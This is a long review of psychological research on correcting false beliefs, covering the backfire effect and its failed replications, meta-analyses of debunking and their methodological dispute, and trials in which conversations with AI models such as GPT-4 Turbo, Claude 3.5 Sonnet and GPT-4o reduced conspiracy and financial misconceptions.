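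Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *The backfire effect* (Sippitt, 2019), a briefing for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined seven major experimental studies. Two, from 2010 and 2012, found some backfire, and the five more recent ones found none. Nyhan and Reifler also said that others had oversold their result. On his website, Nyhan (2024) refers visitors to his later article, *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*.

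### Threatened identity

Researchers have proposed three reasons why corrections might backfire. Nyhan and Reifler's results are the best-known evidence for the worldview backfire effect, in which a correction threatens a belief that is part of someone's political or social identity, and the person defends it by believing it more strongly. If this is right, backfire should be most common on issues that people care about and among people who already firmly believe the claim.

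Wood and Porter ran the broadest test, because they looked for backfire on exactly the kinds of issue where the theory predicts it. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments on statements that Donald Trump made during his 2016 campaign. In both, belief in the false statements stayed lower after an explanation than it had been before.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested the prediction that corrections are more likely to backfire when people consider a claim important. They took several political claims from Wood and Porter and asked people how much it mattered to them, and to society, whether each claim was true. Belief in important claims was no more likely to rise after a correction than belief in trivial ones. Belief was also no more likely to rise for claims that people had believed strongly at the start, and in one of the two experiments it was clearly less likely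 to.

### Repeated myths

In the familiarity backfire effect, the correction makes the false claim more familiar. People tend to believe statements they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Someone who reads that vaccines do not cause autism might later remember "vaccines" and "autism" but forget the "not".

Swire-Thompson and colleagues trace the idea mainly to an unpublished 2007 paper by Skurnik and colleagues, in which people who read a pamphlet of myths and facts about vaccines had less favourable attitudes to vaccines than people who had not read it. Pluviano and colleagues published similar results in 2017, from 120 people, and in 2019, from 60 parents. In the 2017 study, a list of vaccine myths with matching facts appeared to increase false beliefs after a week.

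*Correcting vaccine misinformation*, by Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, repeated the 2017 study with 380 people in Britain. It used the original materials, which included the list of myths and facts, diagrams comparing the risks of diseases and vaccines, and photographs of sick children. A control group read unrelated advice about healthcare. The researchers also added a list of ten myths, labelled as myths, without any facts. If repeating myths causes backfire, this list should have been the most harmful.

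None of the materials did detectable harm, either immediately or a week later. Only the list of myths with facts clearly lowered false beliefs. People who read it were less worried about side effects and less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism than the control group. The bare corrections had no clear immediate effect on either belief. The comparison favours explained corrections, although the list also gave people more to read.

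Ecker and colleagues separately analyzed the third of their sample with the strongest objections to vaccines, with objections weighted by how central they were to each person's identity. These people should have been especially prone to worldview backfire, but they showed none. The researchers also found none when they repeated the analysis with the original study's questions, one for each belief.

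The evidence is mixed on whether corrections backfire among readers who had not already heard the false claim. In the first experiment of *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*, people who had read only a fact-check relied slightly more on the false claim a week later than people who had read nothing. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that this effect did not hold up in general. In 2021, Autry and Duarte found a similar effect with a single story, but not clearly in a second experiment with a wider range of stories.

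Psychologists then tested this possibility in three experiments with 1,156 people in total. In one invented report, a football club denied leaving its star player out of a match because of a failed drug test, although nobody had mentioned a drug test before. Such corrections did not make readers blame the false cause more often, either immediately or after a week. The third experiment used stories that gave readers grounds to doubt the denial. Readers who doubted it mentioned the false cause more in their written answers, but ratings on a scale did not show the same effect. A denial that seems suspicious may therefore spread a new claim.

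### Too many arguments

The overkill backfire effect supposedly occurs when a correction gives so many arguments that the reader finds the simple myth more attractive. An early edition of *The Debunking Handbook* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2011) warned against it and recommended using a few strong arguments. The effect is plausible for readers who lose patience, and it would matter for AI assistants, which can easily produce long explanations.

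In 2019 Ecker and colleagues compared the effects of giving people few or many arguments against doubtful claims. Many arguments lowered belief at least as much as few did, which makes a backfire effect unlikely. But people in an experiment have to look at every argument, whereas a user can stop reading, so a long correction could still work less well than a short one outside the laboratory.

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Cook and BaerbelW, 2020) describes backfire effects as occasional and advises people not to hold back corrections for fear of causing them.

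### Noise that looks like backfire

Researchers kept finding backfire despite its rarity partly because belief ratings are noisy, especially on subjects people have hardly thought about, so some ratings will rise even when a correction has lowered belief.

Suppose that 90 people all have a true belief of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the question is vague, their answers vary, and they are equally likely to mark 3, 5 or 7. A correction then lowers everyone's true belief to 3, so that the second time they are equally likely to mark 1, 3 or 5, whatever they marked before:

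| First answer | People | Average second answer | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3 | None |
| 5 | 30 | 3 | Down 2 |
| 7 | 30 | 3 | Down 4 |

The correction had the same effect on everyone, but the 30 people who first marked 3 seem unaffected as a group. Ten of them will mark 5 the second time, so they appear to believe the claim more than before. If everyone had answered accurately, all 90 would have gone from 5 to 3, and the correction wouldn't have seemed to backfire on anyone.

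This is another case of regression to the mean. Without the correction, people who marked 3 would have averaged 5 the second time, so the correction did lower their second answers by two points.

Some people's ratings of a false claim rise even when they see no correction. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' first experiment, belief rose by at least two points out of ten over three weeks in 13% of ratings after a correction and in 24% without one. The gap was nearly the same in their second experiment. A researcher who looked only at the corrected group could have reported that corrections backfired in one rating in eight. In Ecker and colleagues' vaccine study, 20% of the control group reported stronger false beliefs immediately after reading unrelated health advice.

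Swire-Thompson and colleagues also measured the reliability of each of their 21 false claims by comparing the control group's two ratings. After a correction, belief rose most often for the least reliable claims. The correlations between reliability and how often belief rose were −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments, so reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation between claims. Unfamiliar claims also seemed more prone to backfire, but most of them were also unreliable, and 21 claims are too few to separate the two explanations.

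The claim that Marmite is mainly meat came closest to a real backfire effect. In the second experiment, people who had read the correction believed the claim slightly more three weeks later than the control group had at the start (p = 0.022). But the researchers made this comparison 42 times, for 21 claims in each of two experiments, and chance would produce about one such result even if the corrections had no effect. Most Americans know little about Marmite, so many participants were probably guessing both times.

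Researchers can reduce the noise by asking several questions about a belief and averaging the answers, because the errors partly cancel out. In an earlier review of 31 studies, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer found that single-question measures made up half of all the measures but accounted for 81% of the reported backfire effects. We would expect this if many of those effects were noise.

Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's result, because they asked each student only once, after the article, and compared students who had read different versions. Noise could still have affected that comparison, since the averages of small groups are less certain. Testing several claims and looking at different political groups also increases the risk, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm.

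### What the failed replications leave open

A correction may still backfire in rare cases. Sippitt describes a 2012 study that corrected Sarah Palin's claim that President Obama's health reforms would create "death panels" to decide whether patients kept their care. Among about 900 people, the correction backfired only for Palin's supporters who knew a lot about politics. Well-informed people may be better at thinking of counterarguments, which could explain the result. But noise can also produce subgroup results like this one, and Nyhan and Reifler found in 2010 that political knowledge made no clear difference to how students reacted to corrections.

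These results don't show that corrections work well, since a correction that changes nobody's mind doesn't backfire either. In the vaccine study, neither the diagrams nor the photographs clearly lowered any false belief compared with the control group, and the bare list of myths didn't either immediately after people read it. The correction about stem cell research persuaded conservatives and centrists but not liberals, its intended audience. Pooled estimates from many studies give a better idea of how much corrections usually achieve.

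The failed replications suggest that an AI assistant's correction is unlikely to leave a user more misinformed, but they do not suggest that it will persuade a rater.

### Beliefs change more easily than attitudes

Correcting a false belief may not change people's related opinions. Wood and Porter told Poynter that people who had read corrections had the same policy preferences as people who had not. In *Processing political misinformation*, Trump's supporters believed his false statements less after reading corrections but did not change how they intended to vote. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood similarly found that fact-checks of Trump's speeches in 2016 improved his supporters' factual beliefs but had no measurable effect on how much they liked him.

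People can have many reasons for supporting a candidate, so learning that one of them is false won't necessarily change their minds. They may also have adopted the false belief because they already liked the candidate, in which case correcting it doesn't affect their original reason for liking the candidate.

Correcting beliefs about vaccines doesn't always make people more willing to vaccinate. In Ecker and colleagues' study, none of the materials changed willingness to vaccinate, including the list that reduced people's worries about side effects. According to Sippitt, two earlier studies by Nyhan and colleagues found that corrections lowered belief in vaccine myths, but people who were already very worried about side effects became less willing to vaccinate. Sippitt does not count this as backfire, because belief in the corrected claim fell. A parent who learns that vaccines don't cause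 autism may start to think of other dangers, although these results don't show what the participants were thinking.

Nyhan and Reifler review several earlier experiments, which found that facts sometimes change opinions. When Kuklinski and colleagues gave people in Illinois facts about welfare, their views on welfare policy stayed the same. In a later experiment, students guessed how much of the national budget went to welfare, said how much should, and immediately learned the true figure. These students did change their views. Gilens also changed people's opinions on crime and foreign aid by giving them relevant facts, but Sides and Citrin found that correcting overestimates of the number of immigrants in the United States had little effect on attitudes to immigration. The welfare experiments suggest that a fact has more influence when people can see how it bears on an opinion they have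 just expressed.

### How long the gains last

Few survey experiments include a follow-up, and those that do differ on how quickly the gains fade. In the vaccine study, the list of myths and facts accounted for 3.5% of the remaining variation in people's worries about side effects immediately after they read it, and 1.5% a week later. For the belief that vaccines cause autism, the figure fell from 1.8% to 1.3%. After a week, neither difference from the control group was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons.

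A week after reading the list, people still had fewer misconceptions than before the study. The control group had also improved, although it had read nothing about vaccines, and this narrowed the gap between the groups. Answering detailed questions about vaccines may have made some people think again or look things up.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that corrections still had a large effect after three weeks. People who had read them believed the false claims less than the control group had at the start (d = 1.18 and d = 1.16 in the two experiments). The corrections covered a wide range of subjects, and people had no strong reason to defend many of the claims. The researchers did not ask for ratings immediately after the corrections, so they could not measure how much the effect had faded over the three weeks.

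In their control group, belief in the false claims rose slightly over the same period (d = 0.22 and 0.25), probably because the first questionnaire had made the claims more familiar. The familiarity account predicts that repetition makes false claims more believable, but this happened only among people who had not read a correction.

Outside experiments, people can keep hearing a false claim after a correction. Sippitt cites polls showing that fewer Americans held false beliefs about President Obama's nationality after he published his birth certificate, but that the number later rose. Polls cannot show whether people forgot the correction, stopped trusting it or heard the rumour from someone new.

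## Meta-analyses: how much corrections change beliefs on average

Experiments on corrections give different results partly because some false claims are much harder to correct than others. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and tests whether features such as the topic or the amount of detail explain why results vary. Four meta-analyses published between 2017 and 2023 seem to contradict one another, in large part because they compared different things. One found that corrections have large effects, while another concluded that attempts to correct scientific misinformation fail on average.

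### Four averages

*Debunking* pooled results from 52 independent samples of participants. It found that corrections had large effects, but that the false claims still had much influence afterward. The claims were extremely persuasive in these experiments, with effects of d = 2.41 to 3.08.

Walter and Murphy combined 65 studies in 2018 and found that corrections had a medium-sized effect, according to a summary quoted in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025). *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) used 32 studies with 6,527 participants to estimate how much of a claim's influence remains after a correction.

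The table converts the results to d, assuming equal group sizes, and then to points on a 0–100 belief scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Reported result | d | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* (2017) | Corrected and uncorrected people | d = 1.14 to 1.33 | 1.14 to 1.33 | 29 to 33 |
| *Debunking* (2017) | Corrected people and people who never saw the claim | d = 0.75 to 1.06 | 0.75 to 1.06 | 19 to 27 |
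| Walter and Murphy (2018) | Corrected and uncorrected people | r = 0.35 | 0.75 | 19 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) | Corrected people and people who never saw the claim | r = −0.05 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Chan and Albarracín (2023) | Both comparisons combined | d = 0.19 | 0.19 | No clear meaning |

The two estimates of remaining influence differ by a factor of at least seven. Walter and Tukachinsky's result (p = 0.045) only just reaches statistical significance, so the average influence left in their studies may have been close to zero. The average could also be small because some corrections left much of a claim's influence while others pushed belief below the level of people who had never seen the claim, and the two partly cancelled out. The two reviews also pooled different experiments, and neither figure can serve as a general rate of failure.

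The 2023 meta-analysis was the largest, with 205 effect sizes (standardised results) from 74 studies and 60,861 participants. Chan and Albarracín, who had also worked on *Debunking*, looked at false claims about scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change. The 95% confidence interval around their average ran from −0.06 to 0.43, which includes zero, so they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful. They later found that they had miscoded some effect sizes. The corrected dataset has 245 effect sizes from 75 studies, with a lower average of d = 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26).

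### How the average came out near zero

An experiment with all three groups produces two results. The correction effect is how much less corrected people believe the claim than uncorrected people do. The persistence effect is how much more they believe it than people who never saw it. Chan and Albarracín put a minus sign in front of every persistence effect, pooled these with the correction effects and called the result the debunking effect. With one result of each kind, it is roughly

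$$\text{debunking effect} = \frac{\text{correction effect} - \text{persistence effect}}{2}$$

This equals zero when a correction removes half of a claim's influence. The invented fire study had a correction effect of 1.2 and a persistence effect of 0.8. Its debunking effect would be 0.2, almost the same as the 0.19 Chan and Albarracín first reported, even though the correction removed 30 of the 50 points the claim had added.

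The measure also depends on how persuasive the claim was to begin with, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Claim's effect (d) | Removed | Left | Debunking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claim, fully corrected | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Strong claim, just over half corrected | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Strong claim, 40% corrected | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

A perfect correction and a mediocre one get the same score. The correction in the last row has a negative score even though it lowered belief by 0.8 standard deviations, so Chan and Albarracín are wrong to write that a negative score would signal a backfire effect.

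The central objection to the meta-analysis is that its null result arose because Chan and Albarracín pooled two distinct kinds of effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the meta-analysis. Simmons (2025) had made it a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. He compared the method to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five they failed to lose, and concluding that the diet did nothing.

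Simmons analysed the two effects separately in the corrected data and found d = 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. In a response to his post, Chan and Albarracín give 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) and 0.34 (0.12 to 0.55). The figures differ because the two sides used different statistical models, but both sides found that the two effects were clearly above zero. People believed false scientific claims less after a correction, but still more than if they had never seen the claims.

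### What each side establishes

Butler and colleagues are right that the 2023 average is not evidence that corrections have no effect. Chan and Albarracín now agree and say they never meant to suggest otherwise. They object that they integrated the effects with established multivariate methods rather than simply averaging them. The choice of method makes little difference here, since Simmons found that a simple average of all the effects gives 0.114, and Chan and Albarracín's method gives 0.110.

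They also defend the combined measure on practical grounds. Their registered aim was to find out what makes corrections more or less successful, and they wanted as many effect sizes as possible to do that. Only 28% of the experiments provided both kinds of effect, while 45% provided only correction effects and 27% only persistence effects. This is a reasonable argument for using the combined measure to look for patterns, but not for using its average to judge whether corrections work.

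Chan and Albarracín checked for unpublished studies with a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some results were never published. Studies with weak correction effects seemed to be missing, as did studies with little persistence. Chan and Albarracín suggest that researchers who study corrections may avoid publishing failures, while those who study persistence may avoid publishing cases where little of the claim's influence remained. The plot of the combined effects was more even.

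If they are right, the correction effect of 0.39 and the persistence effect are both probably too high. Subtracting one from the other may cancel some of the bias, but the difference still doesn't show how much a correction lowers belief.

Chan and Albarracín say that debunking a misconception means falsifying it, which requires more than reducing belief in it. They claim that corrections usually fall short of this, and the persistence effect is enough on its own to support that claim because its interval excludes zero. The combined effect can't be used to test the claim, because even a perfect correction would have no fixed score on that measure.

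The correction effect was also much smaller in the science studies than in *Debunking*, where it ranged from 1.14 to 1.33. Scientific misinformation may be harder to correct, perhaps because people often already have beliefs about it. But the false claims may also have influenced people less, leaving less for a correction to remove. Adding the correction and persistence effects gives a rough estimate of the claims' total influence, which was 0.73 in the science studies and 1.89 to 2.39 in *Debunking*. By that measure, corrections removed 53% of the influence in the science studies and 56% to 60% in *Debunking*. Using the direct estimate of the claims' influence in *Debunking* instead lowers its share to between 43% and 47%. These calculations are rough because the effects come from different experiments, but they give no strong reason to think that corrections of scientific claims remove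 a much smaller share.

Even a full correction in this sense can leave a misconception in place. When researchers measure the same people's beliefs several times, they measure persistence relative to what people believed before the study's misinformation. Someone who already thought the sun was yellow, read an article saying so, and returned to their earlier level of belief after a correction would show no persistence. Similarly, someone whose belief falls from 80 to 60 adds to the average correction effect but still thinks the misconception is more likely true than false.

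The two sides also disagree about whether the 2023 paper misled readers. Butler and colleagues checked 52 papers that cited it and counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín checked the same papers and accepted only six. They excluded many of the others because these referred to the debunking effect, including a 2024 paper by van der Linden and Roozenbeek which reported that debunking had on average failed to reduce misperceptions. That statement is false on both sides' figures, and a reader would take it to mean that corrections don't work. They also excluded a 2025 chapter by Albarracín and Zhou, which says that the effect of the correction "did not achieve statistical significance". If Albarracín, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, can describe the result this way, Butler and colleagues' concern about other readers seems justified.

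*Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, an independent reanalysis, reproduced the main results, but the average became statistically significant under some other methods of meta-analysis. One analysis gave a Bayes factor of about 1.4, meaning the data were only 1.4 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. That is very weak evidence either way, but an effect of zero on this combined measure means half a correction rather than no correction.

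Albarracín and Swire-Thompson were on opposite sides of the dispute, but both co-wrote a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association that appeared two weeks later, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). According to the statement, meta-analyses generally show that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. Simmons is more sceptical of all such averages and advises against citing even his own separate figures, because the studies differ so much and some may be invalid.

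### The puzzle about detailed corrections

*Debunking* found that more detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects, which fits the idea that explanations help. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) announced the results, it warned that a brief explanation or simply calling a claim false was largely ineffective. But more detailed corrections were also associated with greater persistence of the misinformation, which surprised the researchers.

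Detail cannot simply have caused both the larger correction effect and the greater persistence of belief. Suppose that everyone in an experiment reads the same claim, which raises belief by 50 points, and that some then read a short correction and others a detailed one. If the detailed correction lowers belief more, less of the 50 points remains. The two results can occur together only if something else also differs between the studies.

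The most likely difference is in the strength of the false claims. Researchers who plant an elaborate, convincing falsehood may also write an elaborate correction. These invented studies produce the puzzling pattern even though the detailed correction works better:

| | Brief correction | Detailed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claim raises belief by | 20 points | 50 points |
| Correction lowers belief by | 10 points | 30 points |
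| Influence left | 10 points | 20 points |
| Share removed | 50% | 60% |

Two other explanations are less convincing. A detailed correction might remind readers of the false claim or give them more points to argue against. Either would help explain why more of the claim's influence persisted, but would also make the correction effect smaller. Experiments on reminders and on the familiarity backfire effect also give little reason to think that repeating a claim does much harm. Alternatively, the two patterns could come from different experiments. If some experiments measured only correction and others only persistence, detail could be associated with a large effect in each set for unrelated reasons.

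Chan drew a different lesson from the puzzle, telling the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the audience seemed to be the key to reducing persistence. The centre's announcement emphasised getting people to think of counterarguments. That may be good advice, but it too rests on correlations across studies.

Several papers quoted in Chan and Albarracín's reply say the 2023 analysis also found that detailed corrections were more successful. In the example above, the combined measure, the debunking effect, rises from 0 points for the brief correction to 5 for the detailed one, correctly indicating that the detailed correction worked better. The persistence effect alone would indicate the opposite. But the debunking effect also rises when a claim is more persuasive, as long as the correction removes more than half of the claim's influence. Some of the apparent benefit of detail could therefore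 still come from differences in how persuasive the claims were.

Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different corrections of the same claim. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* cites a meta-analysis of experiments on scientific misconceptions, which found that messages refuting the misconception worked better than messages that did not. The advantage did not clearly depend on who read them or where. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* also concludes from earlier work that refutations work better than bare corrections, and that long refutations seem to work better than one-sentence ones. But the kind of detail matters. Explaining that a claim came from a lie or a mistake made no clear difference in the warehouse fire experiments.

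### When corrections work better

The meta-analyses report several other conditions associated with a correction's success or failure. Most of these patterns come from comparing whole studies, which also differ in their claims, participants and questions. Only some are supported by experiments that randomly assigned which version people saw.

| Condition | Pattern | Randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|
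| People have thought of reasons for the falsehood | Less correction, more persistence | No, correlation across studies |
| A credible source made the false claim | Less correction | No, correlation across studies |
| A credible source makes the correction | More belief in the correction | Yes |
| People saw the claim several times before the correction | Less correction | No, correlation across studies |
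| Time passes between the claim and the correction | Less correction | Yes, but with no difference in a single story |
| The correction gives a coherent account | More correction | Yes, in most story experiments |
| The topic is politically polarised | Less correction | No, correlation across studies |

The first row comes from *Debunking*. Someone who has worked out why a claim makes sense has reasons to believe it beyond the original report, and a correction may leave those reasons in place. The same could apply to a user who has defended a myth in arguments for years.

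Walter and Tukachinsky found the patterns for repetition, coherence, delay and the source of the false claim. They also found that corrections worked better when they fitted the audience's worldview and when they came from the source of the misinformation. That last result may be hard to apply to an AI assistant, which usually corrects claims that came from someone else.

*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* gives stronger, experimental evidence about the source of a correction. People were more likely to believe a correction, and to trust the person who made it, when that person had traits such as expertise and integrity. Labelling the correction as a fact-check also made it more effective than presenting it as a scientific disagreement. An assistant that presents a settled fact as one side of a dispute may therefore persuade fewer people.

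Walter and Tukachinsky's result on delay concerns the time before a correction, when people can repeat or build on the false claim. In Johnson and Seifert's warehouse story, correcting the claim immediately rather than later did not help, but the whole story took only minutes to read. The time after a correction also matters. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) report that people at first update their beliefs extremely well but rarely sustain the change, and that those who forget a correction are more likely to return to their old belief. An average based mostly on immediate ratings will therefore overstate how much corrections achieve in the long run.

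The evidence on political topics is harder to interpret. Several papers that Chan and Albarracín quote cite the 2023 analysis as finding that polarised topics resist correction. But one cites it as showing that corrections work less well for politics than for health, and another as showing that they work better for politics than for science. Both could be true, since polarised scientific topics may be the hardest to correct. Van der Linden and colleagues describe the findings on health and politics as mixed. Random assignment can't fully isolate the effect of a claim being political, because political and neutral claims also differ in familiarity, plausibility and how easily people can check them.

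The tone of a correction seems to make little difference to how well it works. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that uncivil, affirming and neutral corrections were equally effective, and that corrections worked equally well whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or another user. These results concern what people believe afterwards, not how they would rate the correction.

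## Trials of AI conversations that try to correct false beliefs

Most of the corrections behind those averages were fixed texts, which give every reader the same reasons. In a conversation, an AI model can respond to each person's own reasons. Since 2024, researchers have tested such conversations with thousands of people, mostly about conspiracy theories. The conversations reduced belief in these theories more than would be expected by the many psychologists who thought evidence could hardly change it. Later trials found that a model can also raise belief in a false claim by about as much.

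### The 2024 conspiracy trial

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested the pessimistic view that facts will not persuade believers to give up conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a psychological need, such as a need for control or certainty. The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know many arguments for their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may miss the evidence that convinced a particular person.

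Participants in two experiments described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a short statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed it. The researchers left out people whose rating was below 50. For the treatment group, they gave the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The control group talked with the model about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the three rounds of conversation took 8.4 minutes on average.

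Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. If the roughly 14% who did not answer the follow-up had all gone back to their original belief, the difference would still have been 12.7 points. Among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world, the estimated effect was 5.8 points, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 11.4.

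The standardised effect in the first experiment, d = 1.15, makes the change look larger than it does in points. It implies a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is probably this small because everyone started in the upper half of the scale. With the standard deviation of 25 points used in earlier conversions, the same change would be d = 0.67. Belief in the treatment group fell by about a fifth, which implies an average of roughly 65 after the conversation. Only 27.4% of the group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the needs behind such beliefs remain, and the article notes that most participants still believed their theory.

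The exact figures are also less certain than they first seemed. *Science* published the paper and later issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the paper and its published analysis applied the rules for excluding participants inconsistently. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Their summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months, but the point estimates above come from the original analysis.

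Other trials give further reason to think the result is real. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published one with 1,224 people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially lowered belief compared with two control conditions. Participants who started with unfavourable views of Jews also became more favourable. This shift in attitudes is an encouraging exception, since fact-checks of politicians have usually left attitudes unchanged.

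### Facts, rapport and the AI label

A conversation with an AI model differs from a written correction in several ways. The model supplies facts, but it also listens politely, and people may see a machine as having no side. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) varied these features across eight versions of the conversation, with 1,297 people, to find out which ones matter. Most of the changes did little to weaken the conversation's effect on false beliefs.

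Removing the evidence made the largest difference. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, report that the conversations no longer reduced belief when the model had to persuade people without evidence or rational argument. Belief still fell when the model only supplied facts and did not try to persuade. If rapport alone caused the drop, a friendly conversation without evidence should have produced some of it. Rapport can't replace the facts, though it may help people keep listening.

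Earlier studies found that people are less receptive to advice and corrections labelled as coming from an AI, but believers who distrust human experts might prefer a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the label with 955 people in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Some participants named a conspiracy theory and others a different kind of unfounded belief, according to an earlier version of the paper, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*. The conversations lowered belief whether or not people thought they were talking to an AI.

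Trust still affects how much people change their minds. In the 2024 trial, belief fell more among people who trusted AI and public institutions. The label results show only that the arguments can work without people knowing they are talking to a machine.

### Conversations compared with textbook passages

Corbett and Tangen tested whether a conversation with an AI model corrects misconceptions better than a good written explanation does. Researchers can't learn this from a control group that only chats about an unrelated topic, such as pets. The study had 375 participants and covered common misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Each participant explained why they believed the misconception they had rated highest. One group then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds, another read a textbook-style passage about it, and a control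 group talked with the model about something unrelated.

The table gives average belief from 0 to 100 among people who answered all four surveys:

| Group | Before | Immediately after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the misconception | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| AI conversation about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The textbook passage had a large effect by itself, but discussing the misconception with the model lowered belief by about 10 points more than the passage did, after allowing for starting beliefs. Two months later the difference was 8.1 points, with a plausible range from 17.3 points in favour of the AI to 1.1 in favour of the textbook, so most of the advantage may well have lasted. Corbett and Tangen conclude instead that the two methods converged, because the difference was no longer statistically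 significant.

The gap between the AI group and the control group narrowed from 33 points to 18. About two-thirds of that change came from the control group, whose belief fell although nobody had corrected it. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this fall, because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating.

The passages also addressed the misconceptions only indirectly, so a well-written refutation text might have done better. Because the AI conversation was more direct as well as personal and interactive, the trial doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed.

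After one misconception was corrected, belief in the other 15 changed no more in the AI group than in the other two groups. In the 2024 trial, however, belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed fell by about 3 points. The difference may be because conspiracy theories support one another more than psychology myths do.

### Financial misconceptions

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, could correct ten misconceptions about money, such as the idea that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns. Participants rated their agreement from −100 to 100, so a change of 10 points equals 5 points on the scale used elsewhere. In each experiment, the researchers chose the misconception that each participant agreed with most.

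In the first experiment, people discussed both a misconception and a matter of opinion, such as whether cats are better pets than dogs. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the opinion. On average, people ended up near the middle of the scale instead of rejecting the misconception. The change was still there ten days later, but only 41% of the people invited to the follow-up took part.

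The second experiment tested whether the model has to try to correct people. Some participants talked to a version told to persuade them of the opposite view, and others to a version told to discuss their reasons and "maintain neutrality". A third group wrote down their reasons without AI, and a fourth defined financial terms as an unrelated task. Ross and colleagues counted people as entrenched if they moved at least five points further towards the misconception.

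| Group | People analysed | Change compared with the unrelated task | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 188 | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their reasons | 191 | +1 | 19.6% |
| Neutral discussion with the model | 198 | +2 | 27.6% |
| Model tried to persuade | 144 | −49 | 8.3% |

Persuasion lowered agreement with the misconception by 49 points. The neutral discussion had no clear effect on average agreement, but it more than doubled the share of people who became entrenched. These results are compatible because the average would rise by less than three points if an extra 17% of people each moved 15 points towards the misconception. The increase in entrenchment remained when Ross and colleagues counted only movements of at least 20 points.

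Writing down one's reasons raised entrenchment too, perhaps because it made people think of more reasons. The discussion raised it further, and Ross and colleagues suggest that a partner who takes a belief seriously without challenging it makes the belief seem reasonable. The model may also have agreed with some people. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about each misconception five times, its answers varied, and for several misconceptions its average answer was agreement.

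The neutral discussion is the closest thing in these trials to a hedged answer, and it left some people worse off than an unrelated task did. The model had instructions not to change anyone's mind, so Ross and colleagues go too far in calling the discussion undirected, and the experiment doesn't show what the model would have done if someone had simply raised the subject.

Ross and colleagues conclude that a correction has to be intentional, whereas *Just the facts* found that facts worked against conspiracy beliefs without any attempt to persuade. This apparent conflict may arise because, in the financial experiment, the persuasive version was also given arguments against the misconception, based on reasoning from finance professors, and the neutral version was not. The group that received the attempt to persuade therefore also received the facts.

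Ross and colleagues probably overestimated the persuasion effect, because they removed people from the persuasion group who sent fewer than three relevant messages but applied no such rule to the other groups. They kept 76% of the persuasion group and at least 95% of each of the others. If the people removed under this rule had changed their minds only as much as people who did the unrelated task, the effect would be about 38 points instead of 49, which is still large. The rule cannot explain the entrenchment after neutral discussion, because almost everyone in that group stayed in the analysis.

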